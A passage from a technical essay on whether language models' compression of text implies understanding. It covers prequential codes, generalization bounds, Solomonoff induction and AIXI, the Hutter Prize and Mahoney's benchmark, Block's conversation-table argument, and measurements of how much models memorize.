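An obvious response is to shrink the weights. In *Revisiting Data Compression with Language Modeling*, Tsai (2026) rounded the weights of small, publicly available models from 16 bits to 8, 4, 3 or 2. The table below compares some of the results on the Wikipedia file with the earlier ones.

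| Compressor | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, 16 bits per weight | 8.9% | 1,408.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 16 bits | 8.5% | 255.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 3 bits | 9.3% | 55.6% |
| SmolLM-135M, 16 bits | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| SmolLM-135M, 3 bits | 12.9% | 18.0% |
| SmolLM-135M, 2 bits | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| Small transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0% | 17.7% |

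The best rate in Tsai's experiments is 18.0%, achieved by SmolLM-135M, a model with 135 million weights from the company Hugging Face. At 3 bits each, its weights take up about 51 MB. Cutting each weight from 16 bits to 3 raised the raw rate only from 11.4% to 12.9%, so most of the bits evidently did little for prediction, but cutting to 2 bits ruined the model.

Tsai presents the 18% as a record, but only for models used as they come, with no further training. The last row of the table is a network that Delétang and colleagues had trained from scratch on the first tenth of the same Wikipedia file, and it does slightly better. (Tsai also gave the models more text at a time, so the Llama rows aren't strictly comparable.)

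*Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) combined a successor of SmolLM with several lightweight predictors and compressed a 100 MB Wikipedia extract to 11.74% of its original size, the best result of any system in the paper's comparison. That figure excludes the model's weights, which the receiver needs to restore the text. They take up about 500 MB, five times the size of the extract.

The best program in Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark*, last updated in March 2026, compresses the 1 GB file to 10.7% of its original size, including the decompressor. The program, nncp, is also based on a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. Its decompressor is only 0.6 MB, too small to hold a trained network of any significant size.

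### Sending the training program in place of the weights

The receiver can end up with the trained network without being sent any weights. Sender and receiver start with the same program, which creates an untrained network with the same initial weights. The sender encodes the first stretch of text using the untrained network's almost useless predictions, and the receiver decodes it. Both then train their networks on that stretch in exactly the same way, so their weights remain identical. The sender uses the improved network to encode the next stretch, and the process repeats to the end of the file. The receiver then has both the text and the trained network.

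This is a prequential code. The name is short for "predictive sequential", and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces the principle to the statistician Philip Dawid's work of 1984. If θᵢ₋₁ stands for the weights after training on the first i − 1 tokens, the length of the code is

Σᵢ log₂ 1/p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, θᵢ₋₁)

plus the length of the training program, which is a constant and usually tiny. Compared with the two-part code, the term L(θ) has gone, but the sender has to encode most of the data with a network that is still learning. Every passage also goes into the file before the network has trained on it, so the network can't shorten a passage by having stored it, unless the passage has occurred before.

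*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) examines how many bits it takes to send the labels of MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, to someone who already has the images. With no model, each label takes log₂ 10 bits, for a total of 199,000. A two-part code with 32 bits per weight needs more than 8.6 million bits for the weights alone. Published methods for compressing the weights of trained networks still left more than 400,000 bits. Such networks read over 98% of new digits correctly, so they must have found regularities in MNIST, even though these codes are longer than sending the labels with no model.

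With a prequential code, the same labels took 4,100 bits, about 2% of the length without a model, because the network learned so quickly that most labels took almost no bits to encode. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs in ten categories, the total fell from 166,000 bits without a model to 45,300, while a plain two-part code needs more than 428 million. Blier and Ollivier conclude that deep networks do compress their data, even when the description of the model is counted. The earlier figures were so high because writing out every weight is a very wasteful way to describe a network.

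Random labels are a good test of whether a code counts the model as well as the data. A large enough network can learn to reproduce them perfectly on its training images, so its training loss falls nearly to zero. But no network can predict a random label better than chance before seeing it, so with ten classes, a prequential code still takes at least log₂ 10 bits per label on average. Blier and Ollivier ran a similar test with a code that sends approximate weights, and the total length of weights and random labels never fell below the number of bits needed to send the labels without a model.

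A prequential code takes a lot of computing time to decode, because the receiver has to repeat all the training. In Mahoney's list, nncp takes about 66 hours to restore the 1 GB file, while gzip takes about 17 seconds. Neither description length nor Kolmogorov complexity measures computing time.

### The accounting for a whole training corpus

The argument from compression to understanding is about what a model learns from its training text, so the training corpus, which is far larger than 1 GB, is the natural file to use when adding the weights to the compressed size. In an illustrative example of realistic size, a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights trains once through 15 trillion tokens averaging 4 bytes each. Its loss on that text is 2.7 bits per token by the end of training and averages 2.9 over the whole run.

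The corpus is 60 terabytes (TB). In the two-part code, the weights take 0.14 TB and the text takes 5.06 TB (15 trillion tokens at 2.7 bits each). In the prequential code, the text takes 5.44 TB (15 trillion tokens at 2.9 bits each) and the training program takes a few megabytes at most.

| | Two-part code | Prequential code |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.14 TB | not sent |
| Text | 5.06 TB | 5.44 TB |
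| Total | 5.20 TB | 5.44 TB |
| Compression | 11.5-fold | 11.0-fold |

Both codes shrink the corpus about elevenfold, and the weights make up about 3% of the two-part total. The same weights are 140 times the size of the Wikipedia file. So the objection that premise 2 ignores the model's size is correct in principle but makes little difference here, because a model of this size trained on this much text compresses its corpus well under either code.

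Spread over the corpus, 16-bit weights add 16 × (weights ÷ tokens) bits per token, which comes to 0.07 bits in the example. The figure was higher for LLaMA, which Meta released in February 2023. Its largest version had 65 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about a tenth of the number in the example, so its weights add 0.74 bits per token. With the same invented losses of 2.7 and 2.9, the weights make up 22% of the two-part total and the compression drops to 9.3-fold, while the prequential code still compresses the data 11.0-fold.

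In his talk on compression, given the month LLaMA was released, Jack Rae measured compression by the area under the loss curve, according to Ren. This area is the prequential code length. Unlike in a two-part code, LLaMA's 130 GB of weights don't count toward it, and a bigger model isn't penalized for its size if it learns at least as fast. The weights can be left out because a receiver with the training program could restore the text without being sent them, given enough computing power and a machine that reproduces every rounding error. The result describes the whole training run, so it doesn't measure how much information the finished weights contain.

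### How much of the code describes the model

A popular way to estimate that amount is to take the length of a prequential code and subtract the bits that the text would have taken with the final model from the start. This works because the receiver of the code ends up with both the text and the trained model. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the remainder as the area under the loss curve and above its final level. Yang and colleagues call it the regret.

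In the example, the regret is 0.2 bits for each of 15 trillion tokens, or 375 GB. This must overestimate how much information the model contains, because the uncompressed weights describe the model in only 140 GB.

The excess comes from slow learning. A learner that takes a billion tokens to learn a pattern needs extra bits to encode each of those tokens, even if the pattern itself can be stated in a few bits. If one network took twice as long as another to pass through the same stages and reach the same final loss, it would have twice the regret, even though its weights would contain no more information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same subtraction to estimate a model's description length, and acknowledges that the method is crude and not rigorous.

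Yang and colleagues point out that every bit of a prequential code encodes data, not weights, so the idea that the code "contains" the model needs a proof. They give one for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, showing that the expected regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, measured with a code suited to the weights that this kind of training tends to produce. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the regret also tracked the gap between training and test error, with correlations above 0.9.

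A language model that still has a loss of 2.7 bits per token is far from a perfect fit, so the proof doesn't apply to it. For language models, the safest upper limit on the information in the weights is still the size of the file that stores them, after rounding them as far as possible without making the model much worse.

### Why short descriptions generalize

So far the model's size has counted as bits to subtract from the savings. Size is also directly connected to generalization, which is the best reason to care about it. If a short rule fits a lot of data, it will probably fit new data of the same kind, because there are too few short rules for one of them to fit by luck. A result often called the Occam bound turns this into a guarantee.

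Suppose a rule classifies examples, such as images of digits, and we have m training examples drawn independently from the same source. The training error is the fraction that the rule gets wrong, and the true error is the fraction it would get wrong in the long run on new examples from that source. Consider a single rule that someone picked before looking at the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, the chance that its true error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most

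e^(−2mε²)

Training, however, picks the rule after looking at the data, and it may pick one that did well by chance, so the guarantee has to hold for all rules at once. We therefore fix a prefix-free code for rules in advance, and for a rule with an L-bit description we allow the guarantee a chance of failure of δ × 2^−L, where δ is the total risk we are willing to accept. For a prefix-free code, the values of 2^−L add up to at most 1, by the same coin-tossing argument that proved the source coding theorem, so the chances of failure add up to at most δ.

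It remains to find the ε that gives each rule its allowance. Setting e^(−2mε²) equal to δ × 2^−L and taking logarithms gives

2mε² = L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)

With a probability of at least 1 − δ, then, every rule satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

For a rule with a description of 1,000 bits, 10,000 training examples and a δ of 5%, the square root is 0.187, so a rule with a training error of 2% has a true error of at most 20.7%. With 100,000 examples, the square root falls to 0.059 and the limit to 7.9%. The ln(1/δ) term is small in both cases, so the square root depends almost entirely on the number of bits in the rule per training example.

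The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula. A network with a billion weights gets a good guarantee if it has a short description, for instance because most of the weights are zero or follow from a few others. But the description must use a code that someone fixed before seeing the data. Otherwise, as in the Wikipedia trick, one could train a network and then define a code that describes it with the single bit "1".

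For ordinary networks the guarantee is usually worthless. The MNIST network takes 8.6 million bits to describe and was trained on 60,000 examples, so the margin is about 7, even though an error rate can't exceed 1. A margin of 0.1 would require a description of about 1,700 bits. Yet the network got 98.4% of the test digits right. A short description that fits the data guarantees generalization, but a long one doesn't rule it out. The network might also have a shorter description that nobody has found, which would give a smaller margin.

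### Bounds for language models

Language models raise several difficulties that digit classifiers don't. Surprisal has no upper limit, so a single token given near-zero probability could make the true loss arbitrarily large. The usual remedy is to mix the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a 10% share, no token's surprisal can exceed about 19 bits.

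A more serious problem is deciding what counts as an example. The tokens in a document depend on each other, so only whole documents can reasonably be treated as independent. Suppose the 15 trillion tokens of the illustrative corpus are divided into 15 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. For the 70-billion-weight model, which takes 1.12 trillion bits, the square root is then about 5, which makes the bound useless. If each token could count as an example, the square root would be 0.16 and the bound would be informative.

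In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) obtained the first bounds for pretrained language models that were better than the loss of random guessing. They counted documents as the data points, so they needed extremely short descriptions of the models. They restricted training to a small number of randomly chosen directions in the space of possible weights, so that the sender has to state only how far the model moved in each direction. This worked for models with up to 849 million weights, and larger models had better bounds.

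The restriction was so severe that the resulting models wrote poor text. Later that year Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count individual tokens as data points without assuming that they are independent. They compared the loss on each token with the loss expected given the text before it. These differences average out to zero even when the tokens are closely related, and long-established inequalities apply to such sequences. The gain was large enough for the bounds to cover models people use, including Llama 2 70B, with no change more drastic than rounding the weights.

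Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, used this approach to study why larger models generalize better. They considered models trained with the mix of size and data that makes the best use of a given amount of computing. In this setting, the number of weights per token stays roughly constant as models grow. The bound on the gap between training loss and true loss still gets smaller, because it also depends on how much the loss varies from token to token and how much damage rounding does to the weights, both of which decrease in larger models.

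This result bears directly on premise 3 of the argument. It shows that some of what a large model has learned must hold for the source of its training text, so the model's low loss is not just an accident of that particular text.

How much this guarantees depends on what "the source" means. Bounds that count tokens cover the passages in the training text itself, with each next token drawn afresh from whatever process produced the original. Bounds that count documents cover new documents from the same mixture of websites and books. Neither kind covers a subject, language or type of problem that the mixture lacked. Both also limit only the average error, so a model could satisfy them while doing badly on every token as rare and telling as the murderer's name in a detective novel.

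Models sometimes do much better outside their training data than any such bound would suggest, as Chinchilla did with photographs and speech, but this can't be relied on. The small transformer in the table has a short description, about 6 MB, but it more than doubled the size of the photographs.

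## Compression prizes and the case that better compressors must be smarter

Since 2006, two contests have ranked programs that compress the same Wikipedia text by the size of the compressed file plus the size of the software that restores it. Drawing on a theory of ideal prediction, the organizers expect that a program will have to be intelligent to shrink the text very far.

### Solomonoff's predictor

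Minimum description length selects a single model. The predictor that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the early 1960s instead uses every possible program, weighting each by 2 to the power of minus its length.

To see where the weights come from, imagine feeding coin flips to an interpreter for a general-purpose programming language, as if they were a program. Most runs of flips do nothing useful, but now and then one spells out a working program. The flips begin with a particular program p with probability 2^−|p|, so short programs turn up far more often than long ones. Solomonoff's probability for a text x is the chance that the output begins with x:

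M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|, over all programs p whose output begins with x

The sum counts each program only up to the bit at which it has printed x. To predict the next symbol, we add each candidate to the text and compare the resulting values of M. Programs whose output has already differed from the text contribute nothing, and the shortest of the rest have the most influence.

The Hutter Prize's FAQ page, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, gives the example of the first 1,000 decimals of π, which start with 14159 and end with 01989. Someone who sees no pattern in these digits can neither compress them nor guess the next one. If a program that computes π takes 1,000 bits, and one that lists the digits and then continues arbitrarily takes about 3,300, M gives the π program roughly 2^2,300 times the weight of the listing programs. M therefore assigns a probability close to 1 to the next digit of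 π.

The predictor also copes with sources that involve chance. Suppose a text comes from a source with probabilities D(x), and a program of K bits can compute those probabilities. With probability 2^−K, the coin flips begin with an arithmetic decoder for that source, and the decoder turns the remaining flips into a text with the source's own probabilities. So M(x) is at least 2^−K × D(x), and taking logarithms gives

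log₂ 1/M(x) ≤ log₂ 1/D(x) + K

The left side is the predictor's total surprisal. However long the text, this is at most K bits more than the total surprisal of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. If K is 10 million bits, the excess averages less than a millionth of a bit per token across a corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

This guarantee assumes only that some program can compute the source's probabilities. But nobody knows K for the process that produces human writing. If K is many billions of bits, the bound is useless for a one-gigabyte file, which has only 8 billion bits. And no program can compute M, because some programs run forever without printing anything, and there is no general way to find out which ones.

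### What Hutter proved about AIXI

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's theory from a predictor that only observes to an agent that also acts. As Mahoney describes it, the agent and its environment exchange messages, and the environment also sends a numerical reward, which the agent tries to accumulate. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, considers every program that could be running the environment and discards those that conflict with what has happened so far. It weights each remaining program by 2 to the power of minus its length, then picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

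Mahoney summarizes the result as a proof that the best behaviour is to guess that the shortest consistent program controls the environment, and he concludes that compression is equivalent to general intelligence. That conclusion goes too far, because AIXI is optimal on average across environments weighted by the same weights AIXI uses, which is nearly true by definition. How well it would do in a particular world depends on the choice of programming language, and a bad choice can hurt an agent more than a predictor. A predictor with bad initial weights uses a fixed number of extra bits and recovers, but an agent that starts out almost sure that opening a certain door is fatal may never open it, and so never get the evidence that would correct it.

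The theorem also has no consequences for any compressor that exists. AIXI is uncomputable. Mahoney reports that Hutter found a computable version for environments with a time limit t and a size limit l, but it needs on the order of t × 2^l steps, and for a size limit of only 1,000 bits, 2^l is about 10^301. The theorem doesn't rank imperfect compressors either, so it gives no reason to think that a program that shrinks a Wikipedia file by another 1% would make better decisions. AIXI also plans, which a text compressor doesn't do, and it predicts its own history of actions and rewards rather than a fixed file.

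The organizers' answers include a thought experiment that illustrates the gap. If simple laws and a simple starting state determine everything in the universe, a program of a few kilobytes might be able to print the Wikipedia file. It would simulate the universe until people wrote Wikipedia, then copy out the text. This would be extreme compression, but the program would take far too long to run. Its code would contain the laws of physics and the location of the text in the simulation, but no facts about history, chemistry or the encyclopedia's other subjects.

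### Mahoney's Turing-test argument

Mahoney has another argument, based on the Turing test, that doesn't involve agents. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Mahoney assumes that the judge and the human contestant assign the same probabilities P to everything people might write, so they would answer any question alike. He also assumes that the judge can use P to recognize an unlikely answer.

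Now suppose the machine can compute P for any text. When it receives a question q, it gives the answer a with probability

P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

If the question alone has a probability of 10 in 10^13, and the question followed by "Blue" has a probability of 6 in 10^13, the machine answers "Blue" 60% of the time, as does the person. Each possible answer is as likely to come from the machine as from the person, so the judge can only guess which is which.

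Real judges and contestants don't satisfy the assumptions, but Mahoney argues that this helps the machine. If people assign different probabilities to the same answer, the judge has to allow for normal variation. If the judge is worse at recognizing odd answers than at avoiding giving them, some of the machine's mistakes will go unnoticed.

The argument still holds for a model of everybody's writing, because P covers whole conversations. A reply that contradicts an earlier reply is as unlikely from the machine as from a person, so the model would not mix many people's opinions into a single incoherent character.

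It does require P to be exactly right, though. While the person is typing, a judge who knows both sets of probabilities gains evidence of this from each token, on average equal to the model's excess loss. With an excess of 0.05 bits per token, 1,000 tokens provide an average of 50 bits of evidence, which corresponds to odds of about a quadrillion to one. A nearly perfect compressor could therefore lose to an ideal judge almost every time. Human judges are far from ideal, and a much worse model might fool them, so compression scores are a poor predictor of which models will pass the test.

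P also has to cover the kind of text that judges and contestants produce. An encyclopedia contains hardly any small talk, so a program could predict its articles very well without being able to predict how people answer "How was your weekend?" Even in a mixed corpus, such answers may be so rare that they barely affect the average loss, like the culprit's name in the detective novel.

Mahoney argues more convincingly for a weaker claim, that a better model of text helps with speech recognition, text recognition and translation. The phrases "recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach" sound almost the same, so a speech recognizer that relies on sound alone can't choose between them. It also needs an estimate of how likely each phrase is in English. Text recognition and translation have the same problem. Mahoney wrote in 2006 that nobody knew whether his benchmark would lead to AI.

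### The Hutter Prize

Hutter launched his prize in August 2006 with a fund of €50,000 for compressing enwik8, the first 100 MB of a March 2006 dump of English Wikipedia. In 2020 he raised the fund to €500,000 and switched to enwik9, the first gigabyte of the same dump and the Wikipedia file in the tables above. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* explains the appeal of the measure: "While intelligence is a slippery concept, file sizes are hard numbers."

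Under the Hutter Prize rules, a contestant submits a compressor that turns enwik9 into an archive, and the archive must unpack itself with no other input. The score S is the size of the archive plus the size of the compressor. A contestant who lowers the record from L to S receives

€500,000 × (L − S) / L

provided that the improvement is at least 1%. The organizers charge for the compressor as well as the decompressor to discourage entrants from building word tables by hand, since such a table usually has to go into both and costs its size twice.

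Each program may use 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk, but no graphics processors (GPUs), the chips developers use to train neural networks. The time limit depends on the speed of the machine and is about 49 hours on one core of the organizers' test laptop. The limits are meant to reward ideas over spending. One of the most successful early contestants had no access to a computer with 1 GB of memory and had to cycle 7 or 8 km to use one with half that much.

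| Date | Program | Author | Total size in bytes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | phda9 | Alexander Rhatushnyak | 116,673,681 | (baseline) |
| May 2021 | starlit | Artemiy Margaritov | 115,352,938 | 1.1% |
| July 2023 | fast cmix | Saurabh Kumar | 114,156,155 | 1.0% |
| February 2024 | fx-cmix | Kaido Orav | 112,578,322 | 1.4% |
| September 2024 | fx2-cmix | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll | 110,793,128 | 1.6% |

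The total fell by 5% in five years. Progress on enwik8 had been faster, with a 17% reduction between 2006 and 2017, and Rhatushnyak won all four enwik8 awards. The eight awards since 2006 add up to just under €38,000.

In late June 2026, fx2-cmix was still the latest winner on the prize's list. Its descendants, which had appeared by then or followed later that year, include cmix-lex, by Ibrahim Marcouch, and *cmix-obias*, a submission built on cmix-lex. Its developers made the code 76% faster and used the time saved to run a larger neural network inside the compressor.

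### The benchmark without limits

Mahoney's Large Text Compression Benchmark began in May 2006, three months before the prize, and it also uses enwik9. An entry's score includes the size of the decompressor but not the compressor. *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, 2006) sets no limit on time, memory or disk space.

In Mahoney's ranking of March 2026, the transformer-based nncp came first with 107.3 MB, and cmix came second with 108.2 MB. Cmix mixes the predictions of many small models, uses 31 GB of memory and takes about a week to restore the file. Fx2-cmix came third with 110.4 MB, not counting its compressor.

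Since then nncp has lost its lead. In *tufazip*, Tommy He (2026) reports a total of 105.4 MB, which ranked only second when he submitted it in September. His program, tufazip, uses a single transformer with 163 million weights and combines both ways of accounting for a model. It starts from a small network that he trained beforehand and compressed to 4.33 MB, which counts towards the total. The program copies that network's two layers into twelve, which keep learning as the program processes the file, as in any prequential code. In *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer*, Downing (2026) reports that a dozen compressors could beat tufazip by 21 November. All of them are hybrids that don't rely on a neural network alone. Downing adds that tufazip needs two Nvidia B200 GPUs and takes about a week to compress the file and another week to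 decompress it.

Running on one processor core, fx2-cmix produces a file less than 5% larger than the one tufazip produces on two of the fastest GPUs available. Yet transformers, given far more text and computing power, now write software and prove theorems, while the descendants of fx2-cmix still only compress files. Ranking programs by how small they make one gigabyte of data barely reflects that difference.

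### Inside a winning program

Like the other winners, fx2-cmix predicts the file one bit at a time and passes its probabilities to an arithmetic coder. Orav and Knoll (2024), in *fx2-cmix*, list 461 models in the program. Most are very simple. A context model, for example, keeps a table of situations, such as "the last four characters were *ight*" or "the previous word was *United*", and records which bits followed each one. When a situation recurs, the model predicts the same bits in similar proportions.

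A small neural network, the mixer, combines the predictions. If model i gives a probability pᵢ that the next bit is 1, a basic mixer computes

p = σ( Σᵢ wᵢ ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

With two models that both give 90% and weights of 1, the result is 98.8%, because the mixer treats them as independent evidence. If the two models tend to make the same mistakes, that is overconfident, and the weights need to shrink. After each bit the mixer therefore adjusts every weight by

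η × (bit − p) × ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

where η is a small constant. This is gradient descent on surprisal, the method that trains language models, applied to a network with a single layer. The full program has many mixers, with different weights for different situations, and also a small recurrent network.

The coded text takes up 110.1 MB of the archive, and everything else, including the decompressor, takes up about 0.24 MB, so almost none of the archive is knowledge that the program starts with. The program learns the text's statistics as it processes the file, which makes this a prequential code.

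Some of the gains come from preparing the text. The program replaces common words with short codes from a 44,515-word dictionary, and the order of the dictionary matters. According to Mahoney's notes on the 2006 entries, Rhatushnyak grouped the most frequent words by type, such as pronouns and prepositions, then arranged thousands of others by meaning or suffix. If "Monday" and "Tuesday" have codes that start the same way, what a context model learns about one partly carries over to the other. The version that introduced the grouping by word type was 1% smaller than the one before, and the dictionary was the main change.

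Orav and Knoll also reordered the encyclopedia to put articles on similar subjects together, so that the program would process them while its statistics on those subjects were recent. They used a commercial neural network, voyage-large-2-instruct, to turn each article into a list of 1,024 numbers that reflects its subject. They then reduced each list to a single number, sorted and clustered the articles by that number, and moved some types of page by hand.

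Both techniques use the meaning of the text, but the program didn't discover that meaning. Rhatushnyak knew which words belong together, and a network trained on outside text identified which articles belong together. The rules count the resulting dictionary and ordering toward the total size, but not the knowledge used to make them.

### Content or formatting

To argue for the value of understanding, the organizers removed twelve words from a passage about HTML and XML. Simple pattern matching is enough to guess that "HTML" and "XML" fill the gaps before "documents". A reader who knows English can fill in "represented", and an expert in markup languages might guess "SGML". The gap in "of which there are … types" should be "two", because the passage goes on to list two types.

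The example shows that understanding helps a reader fill gaps, but a compressor that works from left to right reaches the word "two" before the list, so it can't count the items to predict that word. Understanding can only help later, when the compressor predicts that the list will stop after the second item. As with the detective novel, showing that understanding would help doesn't show that the winners used it.

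In the lecture slides *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) doubts that the winning compressors are smarter. He says that they often exploit XML structure and Wikipedia's conventions, and that nobody knows whether they are learning syntax, semantics or just formatting. He suspects that deep semantic understanding adds more to a program's length than it saves in compressed data.

The programs' documentation partly supports him. About a quarter of enwik9 is tables, links, XML and the like, and many of the contexts that Orav added in *fx-cmix* track brackets, table columns, templates and links. But *fx2-cmix* also uses some elementary grammar. It reduces words to their stems and distinguishes articles from conjunctions, and its developers credit the new word types with large improvements. There is less sign that the programs track the content of a Wikipedia article.

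An award requires an improvement of at least about 1.1 MB, or 8.9 million bits. If understanding the subject saved a compressor 3 bits each time it helped, it would have to help with about 3 million of the file's roughly 100 million words, which seems feasible. The difficulty is acquiring that understanding from one gigabyte of text, in two days, on one core.

Fraser's question is also straightforward to test. The size of the compressed text is a sum of surprisals, so one could run two successive winning compressors and add up the later one's savings separately for markup, function words, names and facts.

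He also worries that recent entries are probably overfitted to enwik9. The prize rules allow this, and even allow a program that fails on every other file. The organizers reply that hand-written rules won't improve compression much, and that a program which learns its rules from the data will compress other text well too. Running the winners on a different gigabyte of Wikipedia would show how much of the 5% remains.

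### Why the organizers insist on lossless compression

The contest requires programs to restore every typing error exactly, which may seem to measure the wrong thing because people remember the gist of what they read and forget the wording. The organizers answer that enwik9 contains few errors and that these add about the same amount to every contestant's compressed size. A lossy program can also enter by adding a list of corrections to its output. The errors may even have patterns. Writers with different national keyboards confuse different letters, such as y and z, so a compressor that links these slips to the subject of an article will save bits.

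Mahoney adds that a lossy contest would need human judges and would save little space. If there are 1,000 ways to word a sentence, recording the author's choice takes only about 10 bits.

At the record rate of 0.89 bits per character, a sentence of 100 characters takes 89 bits. Choosing among 1,000 equally likely versions of the sentence takes about 10 bits, so the choice of wording would account for about a ninth of the total. Many sentences have far more than 1,000 possible versions. Because every contestant has to encode the wording, these bits don't change the ranking, but they do make the score a weaker measure of understanding, since a program that understood the content much better would still need them.

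### The size rule

The essayist Gwern, in *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, admires how the charge for size prevents memorization. His complaint is that the same rule excludes the large models with which AI has advanced. He considers a model that is 1 TB larger than its rival and saves 0.01 bits per byte of text. The extra terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the model breaks even after

8 × 10¹² ÷ 0.01 = 8 × 10¹⁴ bytes

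or 800 TB. On enwik9 it would save 1.25 MB, enough for an award if its size didn't count, at a cost of a million megabytes.

The organizers reply that a large network can use a prequential code, which leaves out the trained weights. They also accept larger corpora as a solution. The success of nncp and tufazip on Mahoney's benchmark supports their point about prequential codes. The limit on computing keeps such programs out of the prize. The size rule excludes knowledge from text outside the file, which is most of what a large language model knows.

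Mahoney argued in 2006 that one gigabyte was a good size because it is about as much language as a person takes in over a lifetime. He feared that with much more text, programs could estimate the probability of a sentence by counting how often it occurs, which would produce worse models. Language models have since trained on thousands of times as much text, and this has made them much better.

The organizers hoped that an algorithm that won on a small machine would excel at AI tasks when given a thousand times the resources. After 20 years, Gwern sees almost no influence from the contests on mainstream AI, apart from the use of enwik8 and enwik9 as test files. If anything, AI research has influenced the contests, since contestants have adopted transformers and embeddings from it.

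Gwern proposes replacing the size rule with a cutoff date. Entrants could train on anything before freezing their models. The organizers would then score the models, under a fixed compute budget, on how well they predict the next month's or year's edits to Wikipedia. Every entrant would also receive the current champion's predictions, and the score would count only the bits saved beyond those predictions, so copying them would earn nothing.

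Such a contest would test whether a model can predict which facts will go out of date and which articles will grow. It would no longer measure a complete description, as the prize claims to, and some of the score would depend on events that understanding could not predict. A cutoff date is also a weaker safeguard against memorization than counting the model's size, because an edit made next month may paste in a paragraph that has been on the web for years, and a model that has stored the paragraph will predict it very well.

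## Whether the compression rules out rote storage

A stored paragraph is easy to predict when it turns up again. If language models compressed text mainly by storing it this way, repetition would be the only regularity they had captured, and the argument from compression to understanding would get no further than premise 3. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) report in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* that authors in copyright lawsuits tend to call language models giant copying machines, while AI companies say that the models contain only statistical correlations.

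Simple arithmetic shows that a model can't store its whole training corpus, but some models do contain entire novels. The argument depends on how much of a model's low loss comes from the passages it has stored.

### A table of every conversation

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses purely by rote. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that would fit into an hour. When a judge types an opening sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After each later remark, it searches again for conversations that begin with everything said so far. The machine would have a sensible reply to anything, but Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour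 is intelligent depends partly on what goes on inside the system.

If a language model worked by looking up strings in a table, its good predictions would be evidence only of storage. But the table would be far too big to fit in the model's weights. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, strings of 20 words, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. The table could leave out most of these strings because they are gibberish, but Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that about 10³⁰ sentences of 20 words are grammatical. The entropy of English gives a similar number. At 1 bit per character and 5 characters per word, 20 words carry about 100 bits, so there are about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, strings that a person would be at all likely to write. The weights of a 70-billion-weight model take up only about 10¹² bits.

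That table covers only a single sentence. Block supposes that an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, each chosen from 10¹⁵ meaningful ones, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He replies that the number doesn't matter, because he was arguing against defining intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly, and a definition fails if a counterexample is logically possible.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, asks instead how long such a machine could keep up a conversation under the laws of physics. Speech at 200 words a minute and 5 bits a word carries about 17 bits a second, so the number of possible conversations doubles 17 times every second. A machine that stored one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, would still run out of storage after about 27 seconds. Making it bigger wouldn't help, because signals would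 take too long to cross it. A machine with a radius of one mile and a terabit in each cubic centimetre would last 5.6 seconds.

The argument from compression depends on what is physically possible, since a language model is a file of known size. Block anticipated the appeal to size. He considers a revised definition on which a system is intelligent if it converses sensibly and also avoids an exponential explosion in the resources it needs. He replies that this revision puts a condition on the system's inner workings, which is what he had argued for. Defenders of the compression argument can agree with him, because description length includes the bits in whatever produces the predictions and so measures more than behaviour.

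Block also doubts that avoiding the explosion is enough for intelligence. A computer might work out what a person would say by calculating the path of every particle in that person's body. It would need no table of conversations, but Block thinks it still wouldn't be intelligent. He admits he lacks the space to argue for this properly.

### How much text the weights can hold

A language model working by rote might store just its training text, rather than a table of every possible conversation, and reply with whichever passage fits best. Whether this is possible depends on how much the weights can store.

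In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this by training small transformers on random tokens. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carried 11 bits and a sequence 704. Random sequences have no regularities, so a model can lower its loss on them only by storing them. After long training, Morris and colleagues calculated how many bits the sequences would take to encode with the model's help. For example, if 10,000 sequences contain 7.04 million bits and encoding them with the model's help takes 2 million, the model has stored the other 5.04 million.

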